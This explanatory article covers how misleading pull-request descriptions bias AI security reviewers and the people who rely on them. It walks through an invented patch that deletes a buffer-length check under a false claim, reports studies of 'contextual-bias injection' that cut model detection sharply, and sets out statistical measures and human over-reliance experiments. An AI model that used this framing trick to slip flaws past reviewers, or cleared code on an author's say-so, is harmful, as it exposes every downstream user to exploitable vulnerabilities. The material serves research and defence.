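# Confirmation bias in security code review assisted by language models: how it is measured and whether it can be exploited

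## Security code review, its AI assistants, and the biases in question

In code review, somebody other than the author reads a change to a program before the change becomes part of it. In security code review, the reader looks for flaws that an attacker could use. Language models now do some of this reading. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a product built on one, that reads a code change and comments on it or recommends a decision.

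Bias can enter at two points. The AI reviewer may accept the author's description of the change, and the person who decides may then accept the AI reviewer's conclusion. Studies of the first point measure models and studies of the second measure people, so findings about one do not apply to the other. Some of the evidence concerns code quality in general rather than security flaws.

### One pull request, from author to merge

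Take an invented but ordinary case. A library written in C reads network packets. One of its functions copies a name out of a packet into a buffer with room for 64 bytes (the value of `MAX_NAME`), and the packet's first byte gives the length of the name. A contributor proposes this change:

```diff
 int read_name(const unsigned char *data, char *out)
 {
     size_t len = data[0];
-    if (len > MAX_NAME)
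-        return -1;
     memcpy(out, data + 1, len);
     return 0;
 }
```

The minus signs mark the lines that the change removes. A byte can hold any value up to 255, so without the check, a packet that declares a name length of 255 bytes makes the function write 191 bytes past the end of the buffer. An attacker can often use such a write to crash the program, and sometimes to take control of it.

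The contributor submits the change as a pull request, which contains a diff and metadata. The diff is the lines that the change adds and removes. The metadata is what the contributor writes about the change: a title, a description and a commit message, which is the note that the version-control system Git stores with each saved change. Some studies also count code comments as metadata. Here the title is "Simplify name parsing", and in the description the contributor falsely states that every caller already validates the length, so the check is redundant.

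If the check had entered the library two years earlier as the repair of a reported vulnerability, the flaw would have a CVE record. This is an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register that gives each known flaw in a particular product its own number. A different catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), numbers the *kinds* of flaw. A write past the end of a buffer is CWE-787, a read past the end is CWE-125, and SQL injection, where an attacker inserts database commands through user input, is CWE-89. Researchers use CVE records to find repairs, and the file before and after a repair gives them a matched pair in which they know which version has the flaw. They use CWE classes to compare types of flaw.

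The best-known study of the subject, *Measuring and Exploiting Contextual Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), sampled 250 such pairs from CrossVul, a collection of vulnerable and repaired files from open-source projects. The median file had 707 lines and the median repair had five, so deleting two lines is not unusual. Undoing a repair is also easy, since Git has a command for it. Some repairs only changed a `>` to a `>=` or added a test for a null value, and an author can plausibly describe removing such a check as trimming overhead.

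Once the pull request is open, the project's automated tests run and pass, because none of them sends an oversized name. An AI reviewer posts comments. A maintainer, someone with the right to change the project's code, reads some or all of this and decides whether to merge. If she merges, the flaw goes out with the next release to every program that depends on the library.

Reviewers need the description of a change to understand what the change is for, but the person who writes it may be an attacker. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects for signs of poor reviewing, and one of the signs they counted was a description that is empty or gives no context. Their measures concern the review process in general, with both human and AI reviewers, and not security flaws.

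### What the AI reviewer reads, and who decides

An interactive assistant advises a person, who decides whether to merge the code. For example, a maintainer might ask GitHub Copilot in a chat whether a pull request has security problems. The assistant receives the diff along with the pull request's title, description and commit messages.

An autonomous review agent runs automatically on each proposed change. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe the one used by Strapi, an open-source content management system. When somebody opens a pull request, GitHub starts a fresh machine, which copies the repository and launches Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent follows a prompt in which the project's developers instruct it to look for vulnerabilities and check input handling and authorisation logic, among other things. It posts its findings as comments on the pull request. Other projects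 install a specialised product such as CodeRabbit, which they can configure but whose workings they cannot inspect.

Agents of this kind can search the project's files, its history and the web. In the example, a model that sees only the diff and the description cannot check whether the callers validate the length. An agent can read the callers, and in the history it may find the commit that added the check, perhaps with the CVE number in its message. But the agent may not make these checks, since the description suggests they are unnecessary.

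Zhong and colleagues distinguish reviewers by what the software does rather than by who decides. Their "LLM reviewers" produce comments from the code change, while their "AI agent reviewers" also retrieve project context, run tools and check findings before commenting. They found visible traces of this agent behaviour in 360 of 384 sampled pull requests with agent reviewers.

The maintainer still makes the decision when using an interactive assistant. For an autonomous agent, the project's settings determine whether the agent can approve changes or its verdict is just one comment among many. Alexopoulos and colleagues say that projects still typically combine automated and human review. Their worst case is a project that automatically merges whatever the AI reviewer approves.

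The two kinds differ mainly in how a product is used. Copilot is the standard example of an interactive assistant, but it also runs code review automatically on every pull request for more than 12,000 organisations, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

### How common AI review is

The best independent count covers only pull requests that AI agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures and accounts of AI products. They identified 2,830,284 agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had received at least one AI review. The number of reviewed pull requests is a lower bound because the search misses reviews without a recognisable signature. Agent-written pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than 100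 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

Well-known projects seem to use AI reviewers far more. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 35% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had at least one review from an agent (11,659 of 33,596). Of those, 7,625 had no recorded review from a person, though a maintainer may still have read some of them and merged them without writing anything.

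The available figure for pull requests in general, including those that people write, comes from PullFlow, a company that sells code-review software. According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, PullFlow reported that 14% of 40.3 million pull requests in 2025 had AI review. None of these figures separates security review from review for other purposes.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. That code has to be reviewed, which creates pressure to automate the review.

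### The biases, on the same pull request

**Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already expects. Suppose the maintainer has merged forty sound patches from this contributor and expects the next one to be sound too. To check the claim in the description, she opens one of the callers, finds a length test there, and stops looking because the test fits her expectation. She misses that it limits the size of the whole packet and doesn't check the name.

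The **framing effect** is a change in judgement caused by how the same content is presented. It does not require a prior expectation. An experimenter can test for it by showing reviewers the same diff under the titles "Remove length check" and "Remove redundant length check" and comparing the verdicts. Alexopoulos and colleagues apply the idea to code review by treating the diff as the substance and the metadata as the presentation, since the author's description of a change does not affect whether a vulnerability is present.

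That mapping is not quite exact. In textbook cases of framing, the two wordings carry the same information, as when a doctor quotes either a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. The statement that every caller validates the length is a factual claim, and from an honest author it would be decent evidence. A reviewer can reasonably give it some weight, but it is a mistake to give it so much that the code no longer matters.

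**Anchoring** is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the first value seen. If the AI reviewer opens with "Security: 9/10", a maintainer who would have scored the change 4 on her own may mark it down for the missing check, but only to 7. The change's author can also set an anchor by labelling it "low risk".

In language models, **sycophancy** is the tendency to agree with the views a user has expressed, at the expense of accuracy. It arises most naturally with an interactive assistant, as when a maintainer types "this looks fine to me, do you see any problem?" and the model reports none. It is less clear whether the term applies in an autonomous pipeline, because the author of the pull request is not the agent's user. The agent's instructions come from the project, and the description is part of the material under review. A model that still defers to the description may be extending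 sycophancy to any confident statement in its input, or it may simply be treating the description as accurate.

**Automation bias** is a person's tendency to follow an automated aid's output and discount evidence against it. It takes two forms. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the aid raises no alarm. For example, the AI reviewer posts only two remarks about spacing, so the maintainer assumes the change is secure and never examines the deleted lines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* relays similar anecdotes about developers who approve a change whenever the AI review has no real comments. In an error of commission, the person follows the aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. The maintainer might notice the deleted check and be about to object, but drop the objection after reading the AI reviewer's statement that the check was redundant.

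Over-reliance means accepting an aid's advice when the advice is wrong. Automation bias is one explanation for it, but a maintainer with ninety pull requests in her queue may instead accept bad advice because she has no time. How far accountability or training can change this is a question for later, though Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

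These tendencies overlap, and a single bad merge can involve several. Automation bias can work through confirmation bias when a maintainer trusts an AI reviewer's approval and then reads the code looking for reasons why the approval is right. Nobody could separate the two by looking only at the outcome, so an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time, such as the wording of the description, the opinion the user voices, or whether the person sees an AI verdict.

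### Two links in a chain

The first link is the effect of the author's words on the model's verdict. To test it, researchers keep the code fixed, change what they tell the model about it, and count how often the verdict changes. The second link is the effect of the model's verdict on the person's decision. To test this, researchers give human reviewers a correct AI review, a wrong one, or none, and compare what the reviewers find.

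When the AI assistant is interactive, an attacker succeeds only if the model is misled and the maintainer also misses the flaw. Where an agent can approve and merge code alone, misleading the model is enough. Multiplying the separately measured failure rates of the model and the maintainer can underestimate the risk in the interactive case, because both read the description and the sentence about the callers can mislead them at the same time.

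### Why the name of the effect matters

In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Alexopoulos and colleagues called the effect they measured "confirmation bias". In the revised version, which has a new title, they call it the "framing effect" and call the attack "contextual-bias injection". In both versions they tested how language models, and products built on them, look for security flaws, but they did not test human reviewers. They acknowledged this in the March version, adding that in their judgement some of their artificial pull requests would certainly have made a person suspicious. That may well be right, but they collected no data on it.

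The newer name is better because confirmation bias requires a prior belief, which the models in the study may not have had. In the first experiment, the researchers gave models the same files under five prompts: one neutral, two that suggested or asserted that the code had a vulnerability, and two that suggested or asserted that it had none. Verdicts shifted with the prompt, greatly for some models. But a model told "this code is secure" may treat the statement as an instruction about what to answer, or as honest testimony from someone who knows the code. It may also raise its decision threshold, the amount of suspicion it needs before it flags anything, without reading the code any differently.

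To show confirmation bias proper, an experimenter would first have to establish what the model expects and then show that this expectation steers its search; a changed verdict alone is not enough. For example, the experimenter could show that an agent that expects safe code opens fewer of the callers or stops at the first length check it finds.

The distinction affects which remedy would work. If the model is reacting to a sentence in its input, then metadata redaction, which removes the author's descriptions before the AI reviewer sees the change, should remove the effect. If the expectation came from somewhere else, such as the model's training or how tidy the code looks, it would remain after redaction. The remedy would then have to change how the model searches the code, for example by requiring the agent to open every caller before it accepts that a check is redundant.

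## How a reviewer's bias is measured

Researchers test whether a statement about a file's security changes an AI reviewer's verdict by giving the model matched pairs of vulnerable and repaired files. They keep the task and answer format the same and vary only the statement. A neutral prompt doesn't say whether the code is secure, while another prompt adds, for example, that the file is free of SQL injection. If the verdicts differ between the prompts by more than the model's ordinary run-to-run variation, the added statement must be the cause.

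The repaired files help determine why detection falls. A model that flags fewer vulnerable files when told the code is secure may have become worse at recognizing vulnerabilities, or it may only have raised its decision threshold, in which case it will also flag fewer repaired files. Because a typical repair changes only a few lines, the model cannot use length, style or project to tell the vulnerable files from the repaired ones.

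### Rates, and changes in rates

The two basic measures are the detection rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

$$H = \frac{\text{vulnerable files flagged}}{\text{all vulnerable files}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{repaired files flagged}}{\text{all repaired files}}$$

The effect of a statement is the change in each rate from the neutral prompt:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{statement}} - H_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad \Delta F = F_{\text{statement}} - F_{\text{neutral}}$$

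A change of five percentage points means more near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so researchers often add Cohen's *h*, which stretches the ends:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A rise from 50% to 55% gives an *h* of 0.10, and a rise from 1% to 6% gives 0.29. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The maximum is π, about 3.14.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model, gave the most extreme result among the six models that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested:

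| | Neutral prompt | Told that the flaw is absent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable files flagged | 240 of 247 (97.2%) | 9 of 247 (3.6%) | −93.5 points |
| Repaired files flagged | 242 of 250 (96.8%) | 5 of 250 (2.0%) | −94.8 points |

For detection, *h* is 2.80 − 0.38 = 2.42. False alarms fell slightly more, with an *h* of 2.50, so the drop in detection doesn't show that the model was a competent reviewer under the neutral prompt. The model judged 248 of the 497 files correctly under the neutral prompt and 254 under the reassuring one, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the statement's effect.

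Because the model judges the same files under every prompt, the verdicts come in pairs, and a good significance test uses the pairing. McNemar's test ignores the files on which both prompts gave the same verdict and checks whether the rest changed more often in one direction than the other. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models true or false notes about C and C++ functions. With false reassurance, one model cleared ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had cleared with true notes. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 85 tries. Alexopoulos and colleagues used a test for independent samples, which ignores the pairing. That makes no difference for a fall of 93 points, but it might for Claude Opus 4.5, whose fall of 6.9 points they reported as not significant.

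### Ability to tell files apart, and readiness to flag

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two things. Suppose that a reviewer forms some amount of suspicion about each file and flags the file when suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from file to file, along one bell curve for vulnerable files and another for repaired ones. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The decision threshold, written *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

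$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly 1 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A reviewer with a positive *c* is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative *c* is eager to. Shown one vulnerable and one repaired file, a reviewer would pick out the vulnerable file 50% of the time with a *d′* of 0 and 76% of the time with a *d′* of 1.

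For GPT-4o-mini the values are:

| | *z(H)* | *z(F)* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 1.91 | 1.85 | 0.05 | −1.88 |
| Told that the flaw is absent | −1.79 | −2.05 | 0.26 | +1.92 |

The threshold moved by 3.80 units, and the model went from flagging nearly everything to flagging nearly nothing. Discrimination was close to zero both times, so the statement changed the model's readiness to flag far more than its ability to tell the files apart. But because the model could barely tell them apart to begin with, this result can't show what a reassuring statement does to a reviewer that discriminates well. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which discriminated best of the six, had a *d′* of only about 0.5 under the neutral prompt.

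The rise in *d′* from 0.05 to 0.26 is not good evidence of an improvement. The *z* function is so steep near 0% and 100% that a few files can change *d′* substantially. If GPT-4o-mini had flagged two repaired files under the reassuring prompt instead of five, *d′* would have been 0.62, and if it had flagged nine, 0.01. Near 50%, a change of three files in 250 moves *d′* by only 0.03. Rough 95% intervals for the two values run from −0.4 to 0.5 and from −0.2 to 0.7, so neither differs clearly from zero. The change in threshold, however, is many times larger than its uncertainty.

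When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the formulas give infinite values. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a flag to each count of flags and one file to each total. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied it to language models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. With this correction, GPT-4o-mini's *d′* values become 0.05 and 0.25, and the threshold shift becomes 3.75. These values are finite, but the correction can't recover information that the extreme rates don't contain.

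The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths. When the widths differ, moving the threshold changes *d′* even if the underlying evidence stays the same, so a small change in *d′* between prompts is weak evidence that a model has become better or worse at the task. Correcting for this requires measuring each model at several thresholds and fitting the widths of the curves, which takes more than two prompts.

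The same pattern appears in other models. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 matched pairs of C and C++ functions with reassuring or alarming context. Across 48 comparisons, each point of change in the detection rate came with a 0.99-point change in the false-alarm rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar result outside code, when 13 models decided whether to refuse requests. The system prompt affected the threshold for refusing much more than it affected how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined models' judgements about texts. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was stuck at an extreme, the threshold moved reliably in all of them, and discrimination changed reliably in three.

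Extreme rates cause another problem when researchers compare reassuring statements with alarming ones. GPT-4o-mini already flagged 242 of the 250 repaired files under the neutral prompt, so an alarming statement could add at most eight flags. A tiny effect there does not mean that the model resists alarming statements. Liu and Gao tried to deal with this by measuring how far false notes move verdicts towards their own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations in the code:

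$$\Delta_{\text{assurance}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false assurance}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alarm}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$$

Liu and Gao compute the assurance term on vulnerable functions and the alarm term on repaired ones. *A* is zero when a model follows both kinds of false note equally, as it would if the notes only changed how readily it flags code, and positive when it follows false reassurance more. They acknowledge that the size of *A* still depends on how far a model's verdicts can move in each direction.

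### Why a flag is not yet a finding

All these rates count a vulnerable file as detected if the model labels it vulnerable, whatever reason it gives. A model that flagged 97% of files regardless of their content would have a detection rate of 97%, even if it never identified an actual flaw.

To correct for this, Alexopoulos and colleagues read the stated reason for every flag on a vulnerable file and compared it with the actual repair. Two of them independently marked each reason as correct, incorrect or too generic to judge. The useful measure is then the rate of correct findings:

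$$\text{correct-finding rate} = H \times \frac{\text{flags that name the real flaw}}{\text{all flags on vulnerable files}}$$

Under the neutral prompt, most flags from five of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini, were for something other than the real flaw. GPT-4o-mini's rate of correct findings was therefore below 49%. Under the reassuring prompt, eight of its nine flags were for the real flaw, which put its rate of correct findings at 3.2%. That is still a large drop, but from a much lower starting point than 97%.

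The correction changes the conclusion for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its detection rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5%, but the share of its flags that identified the real flaw rose from 42.4% to 58.5%. Multiplying the two gives a rate of correct findings of about 41% before and 44% after, so the net drop in detection came from cases where the model had flagged vulnerable code for the wrong reason.

Alarming or unusual context can also lead a model to flag vulnerable code without identifying the actual flaw. When Shahriar and colleagues attributed code to a prestigious security engineer, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable samples that it had labeled safe both with the neutral prompt and when the code was attributed to a junior developer. It identified the actual flaw in two of the nine. In one of the others, it missed a failed assertion that could crash the program and reported a dangling pointer that did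 not exist.

The false-alarm rate also needs checking, because a repaired file may still contain other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags on repaired files and judged that 181 were false alarms and 59 pointed to real bugs elsewhere in the file. The raw false-alarm rates are therefore too high, and *d′* understates how well the models find flaws in general. It is still a fair measure of how well they notice whether a particular repair is present, which is what matters when an attacker removes that repair.

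### Measuring what people do with an AI review

Most measures of bias in human reviewers describe what happens to the AI's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used several of these measures with 29 developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, a study of code quality rather than security. They measured what share of the AI-reported issues the reviewers kept in their final reviews, how many different lines they commented on, and how many issues they reported that the AI had not.

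Each of these measures is ambiguous on its own. A reviewer may keep 90% of the AI's comments because she trusts the AI too much or because 90% of them are good. If reviewers with an AI review comment on fewer different lines, the AI may have narrowed their attention, or it may have pointed them to the lines that matter. Counting the new issues that reviewers find is better, but the AI will tend to have reported the obvious ones already, so those left for the reviewer are harder. The fair comparison is between how many of the issues missed by the AI reviewers find with its review and how many they find without it.

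Another group of measures records a decision, shows the person some advice, and records the decision again. For a score, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{first score}}{\text{advised score} - \text{first score}}$$

In the earlier example of anchoring, the AI's 9 drew the maintainer from 4 to 7, which is three of the five points and a weight of 0.6. For yes-or-no decisions, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out three measures:

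$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to the advice}}{\text{decisions that first disagreed with it}}$$

$$\text{reliance on right advice} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then switched to right advice}}{\text{wrong at first, with right advice}}$$

$$\text{self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, and kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right at first, with wrong advice}}$$

In an invented example, two groups of reviewers each disagree with the AI on 40 changes, and the AI is right on 30 of them. The first group switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 30 and on 6 of the 10 where the AI is wrong. The second switches on all 30 and on none of the 10. Both groups have a switch fraction of 75%, but the first scores 80% for reliance on right advice and 40% for self-reliance, while the second scores 100% on both. Over-reliance is 100% minus self-reliance, so it is 60% in the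 first group and zero in the second.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice in various fields, and 20 of them asked for a decision before showing the advice. The formulas need that first decision, but a maintainer who opens a pull request usually finds the AI's comments already there. Making people decide first is also known to reduce over-reliance, so these experiments probably report less of it than ordinary code review would produce. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

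Researchers can also measure reviewers' attitudes to the source of a repair by seeing whether they switch their choice after being told who wrote it. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two repairs for a security flaw, told them that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them choose again. AI had written both. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the repair they chose, and told others that AI had. The study needed both groups because some people will switch after a second look whatever they are told.

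### A design that would isolate the effect on people

An experimenter can measure how an AI verdict affects human reviewers without asking them to decide before they see it. The experiment includes both correct and incorrect AI verdicts on vulnerable code, and both on code that isn't vulnerable. Another group reviews the same code without AI.

| | Vulnerable code | Clean code |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a flaw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
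| AI reports no flaw | Verdict wrong | Verdict right |
| No AI review | Unaided detection rate | Unaided false-alarm rate |

The harm from wrong verdicts is then:

$$\text{omission effect} = H_{\text{no AI}} - H_{\text{AI reports no flaw}}$$

$$\text{commission effect} = F_{\text{AI reports a flaw}} - F_{\text{no AI}}$$

When the AI's verdict is right, the same comparison with reviewers who have no AI measures how much it helps. Without that group, a study can't separate harm from help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions said to come from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The 60-point gap shows that they followed the suggestions, but not how they would have done alone.

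Each row of the table has the same form as the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, except that the AI's verdict replaces the author's statement, so an experimenter can compute *d′* and *c* for each row. If a clean verdict only makes reviewers more reluctant to flag code, *c* rises and *d′* stays at its unaided level. If the verdict makes them stop reading the code, *d′* falls too.

Grouping the results by whether the verdict was right would make it hard to separate how well reviewers examined the code from how much they relied on the verdict. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people's *d′* was highest with a correct aid, lower with no aid and lowest with an incorrect one. A person who copied the aid without looking at the image would produce the same order, so the result shows reliance on the aid but is little evidence of how well people examined the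 images.

If the four AI cells were filled equally, the AI would be wrong half the time, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it. The mammogram experiment avoided this by making the first ten suggestions correct and only 12 of the next 40 wrong. In code review, the experimenter would also have to write the wrong comments as fluently and specifically as the right ones, and keep the code author's description the same throughout, since it can mislead the reviewer directly. Tufano and colleagues included a group without AI, but every program they used contained planted issues, so they could not measure false alarms on clean code.

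### When following the verdict is reasonable

Even a large omission effect would not prove that people acted irrationally. Suppose a maintainer judges 70 of 100 changes correctly on her own and the AI judges 90 correctly. If she always follows the AI, she accepts all ten of its wrong verdicts, which is an over-reliance rate of 100%, but she also gets 20 more changes right than she would alone. Unless she can tell which ten verdicts are wrong, she has no better policy. This is automation bias only if she discounts evidence against a verdict, such as a caller that plainly does not check the length.

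How much weight a clean verdict deserves depends on how much more often the AI clears clean code than vulnerable code:

$$\text{odds of a flaw after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{AI reports no flaw} \mid \text{vulnerable})}{P(\text{AI reports no flaw} \mid \text{clean})}$$

If the repaired files are treated as clean code, the fraction for GPT-4o-mini is 0.89 under the neutral prompt and 0.98 under the reassuring one. A fraction of 1 would mean the verdict is uninformative, so deferring to this model would be a mistake under either prompt.

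The same reasoning applies to a model that reads an author's statement. For a reviewer who weighs both kinds of error equally, the best threshold is:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{vulnerable})}$$

If the statement justifies a belief that the code is 90% likely to be clean, the best threshold is 1.1 for a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 and 2.2 for one with a *d′* of 1. The first would still catch 46% of the vulnerable files and the second about 4%. As *d′* approaches zero, the best policy is to ignore the code and repeat the statement, which is roughly what GPT-4o-mini did. Its large shift therefore does not prove faulty reasoning if there was good reason to believe the statement. There is no good reason to believe an attacker's statement, and missing a vulnerability usually does more harm than a false alarm, which should lower the threshold.

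Researchers can test whether a model gives a statement too much weight by telling it how often the thing it is looking for occurs, then comparing the shift in its judgement with the shift that probability theory prescribes. *Represented but misread* reports such a comparison for judgements about texts. Models trained only to predict text shifted too little, and two of the versions with further training shifted too much.

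Shahriar and colleagues argue that the changes they saw in security verdicts were bias, partly because alarming context raised false alarms almost as much as detections. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a reviewer who sensibly lowers the threshold for reporting a flaw after a credible warning will also raise more false alarms. Their evidence from invented flaws is stronger, because even a credible warning doesn't justify reporting a flaw that isn't there. Their test of context that had little to do with security is also stronger evidence. Describing the code's author as having a good or bad record on runtime efficiency changed the open-weight models' security verdicts, on average, at least as much as describing the author's security expertise.

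## What people find when a machine has reviewed the code first

Human reviewers miss many security flaws that they would recognise if they were looking for them. Any claim about how an AI review affects people needs that baseline, and *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) provides a good measurement of it from an experiment without AI. In the experiment, 150 people reviewed the same Java change online, with varying instructions about what to look for. Most participants were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience.

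### Reviewers who work alone

The 160-line change let users register for a web service and contained two vulnerabilities. It hashed passwords with MD5, an old algorithm fast enough for attackers to guess passwords by brute force (CWE-327). When the database returned an error, the code also wrote the failed query, including the user's details, to a log file (CWE-209). Two security engineers who tried the task in advance found both flaws.

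Braz and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The other three read a definition of a vulnerability and a request to review the change for security, and two of these also worked through a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers adapted from one by OWASP, a web-security foundation. The shorter one had seven, all relevant to this change.

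| | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Each reviewer had two flaws to find. Those without instructions found 12% of the flaws, and those who got only the request found 54%. Braz and colleagues describe this as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of finding a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The detection rate was about four and a half times as high. The checklists made no significant difference.

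Some of the gain may come from people reporting flaws they would otherwise have noticed but not mentioned, because they thought security was somebody else's job. Three people in the group without instructions said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be "some separate security assessment". Others said they had concentrated on readability or structure. The experiment had no clean version of the code, so it can't show how many false alarms the request produced.

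The remark about a separate assessment matters for AI review because an AI reviewer can look like one. A maintainer who already tends to leave security to others has a better reason to do so when a bot comments on every pull request. This is a guess about how the attitude would carry over, since nobody in this experiment had such a bot.

The checklists' failure is weaker evidence about AI review than it might seem. Many reviewers missed the MD5 flaw because they didn't know that MD5 was weak, and a checklist question about the choice of algorithm doesn't help someone who believes the choice is fine. One participant with a checklist thought about the algorithm and judged MD5 "a good choice". A competent AI comment would supply the missing knowledge by stating that MD5 is broken and explaining why.

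People still seem to need to be asked for security when they have AI help, at least when they write code. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, studied developers who used AI assistants to write password-storage code and found that explicit security instructions could steer them away from convenient solutions and towards secure ones.

### Developers with a GPT-4 review

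Tufano and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on human reviewers with an AI review, which concerns code quality in general. They took six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, each in a Java and a Python version. They planted 48 issues in these 12 files, which ranged from 75 to 528 lines. About 14 were functional bugs, such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The rest made the code harder to maintain or understand, such as duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code.

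The 29 developers had 11 years of programming experience on average, and nearly all had taken part in code review before. They worked in an ordinary code editor under three conditions:

- In the manual condition, they reviewed the program from scratch.
- In the GPT-4 condition, they started from a review that ChatGPT Plus had written in response to a one-line request for a detailed code review.
- In the perfect-review condition, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the participants that it was automatic.

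Participants could delete, edit or add to the comments they started with. Each was meant to do one review per condition, but not everyone finished, so Tufano and colleagues selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same programs reviewed in each condition.

| | Manual | GPT-4 review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
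| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

According to the paper, developers kept 89% of the AI's issues on average, but the means in the table give 81%. Both figures can be right if developers who received long lists dropped a larger share of the issues than those who received short ones.

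Keeping a comment had no consequences for these participants, since no author would argue about it or have to do the work it called for. In real projects the figure can be much lower. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study by Lin and others, which found that developers on open-source projects rejected most of the comments that review agents made. So 89% is a poor estimate of how often maintainers follow an AI reviewer.

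The extra issues in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1, for an issue that needn't delay approval, to 3, for a showstopper. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues people found on their own averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only moderately, though one rarely gave a 1 where the other gave a 3.

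The AI reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average, yet the final reviews of developers who saw them covered a median of 50%, the same as reviews done without AI. Tufano and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's comments biased the developers, who then found hardly any planted issues beyond those the AI had listed. They recommend showing developers the AI review only after they have finished their own.

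### Whether the AI review narrowed the search

The equal medians have another possible explanation, which involves no bias at all. Suppose that GPT-4 and the developers tended to find the same issues, because some issues are easy and others are hard. Then a developer who would have found 50% alone gets a list with most of those on it, adds the few that are missing, and ends at 50%. If instead the two found issues independently of each other, a developer who searched as hard as before and kept all the valid comments should have reached about

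$$1 - (1 - 0.42)(1 - 0.50) = 0.71$$

of the planted issues. A result of 50% therefore means either that the AI and the people overlapped almost completely, or that people searched less once they had the AI's list, or some of both. The calculation mixes a mean with a median, so it is only a rough guide.

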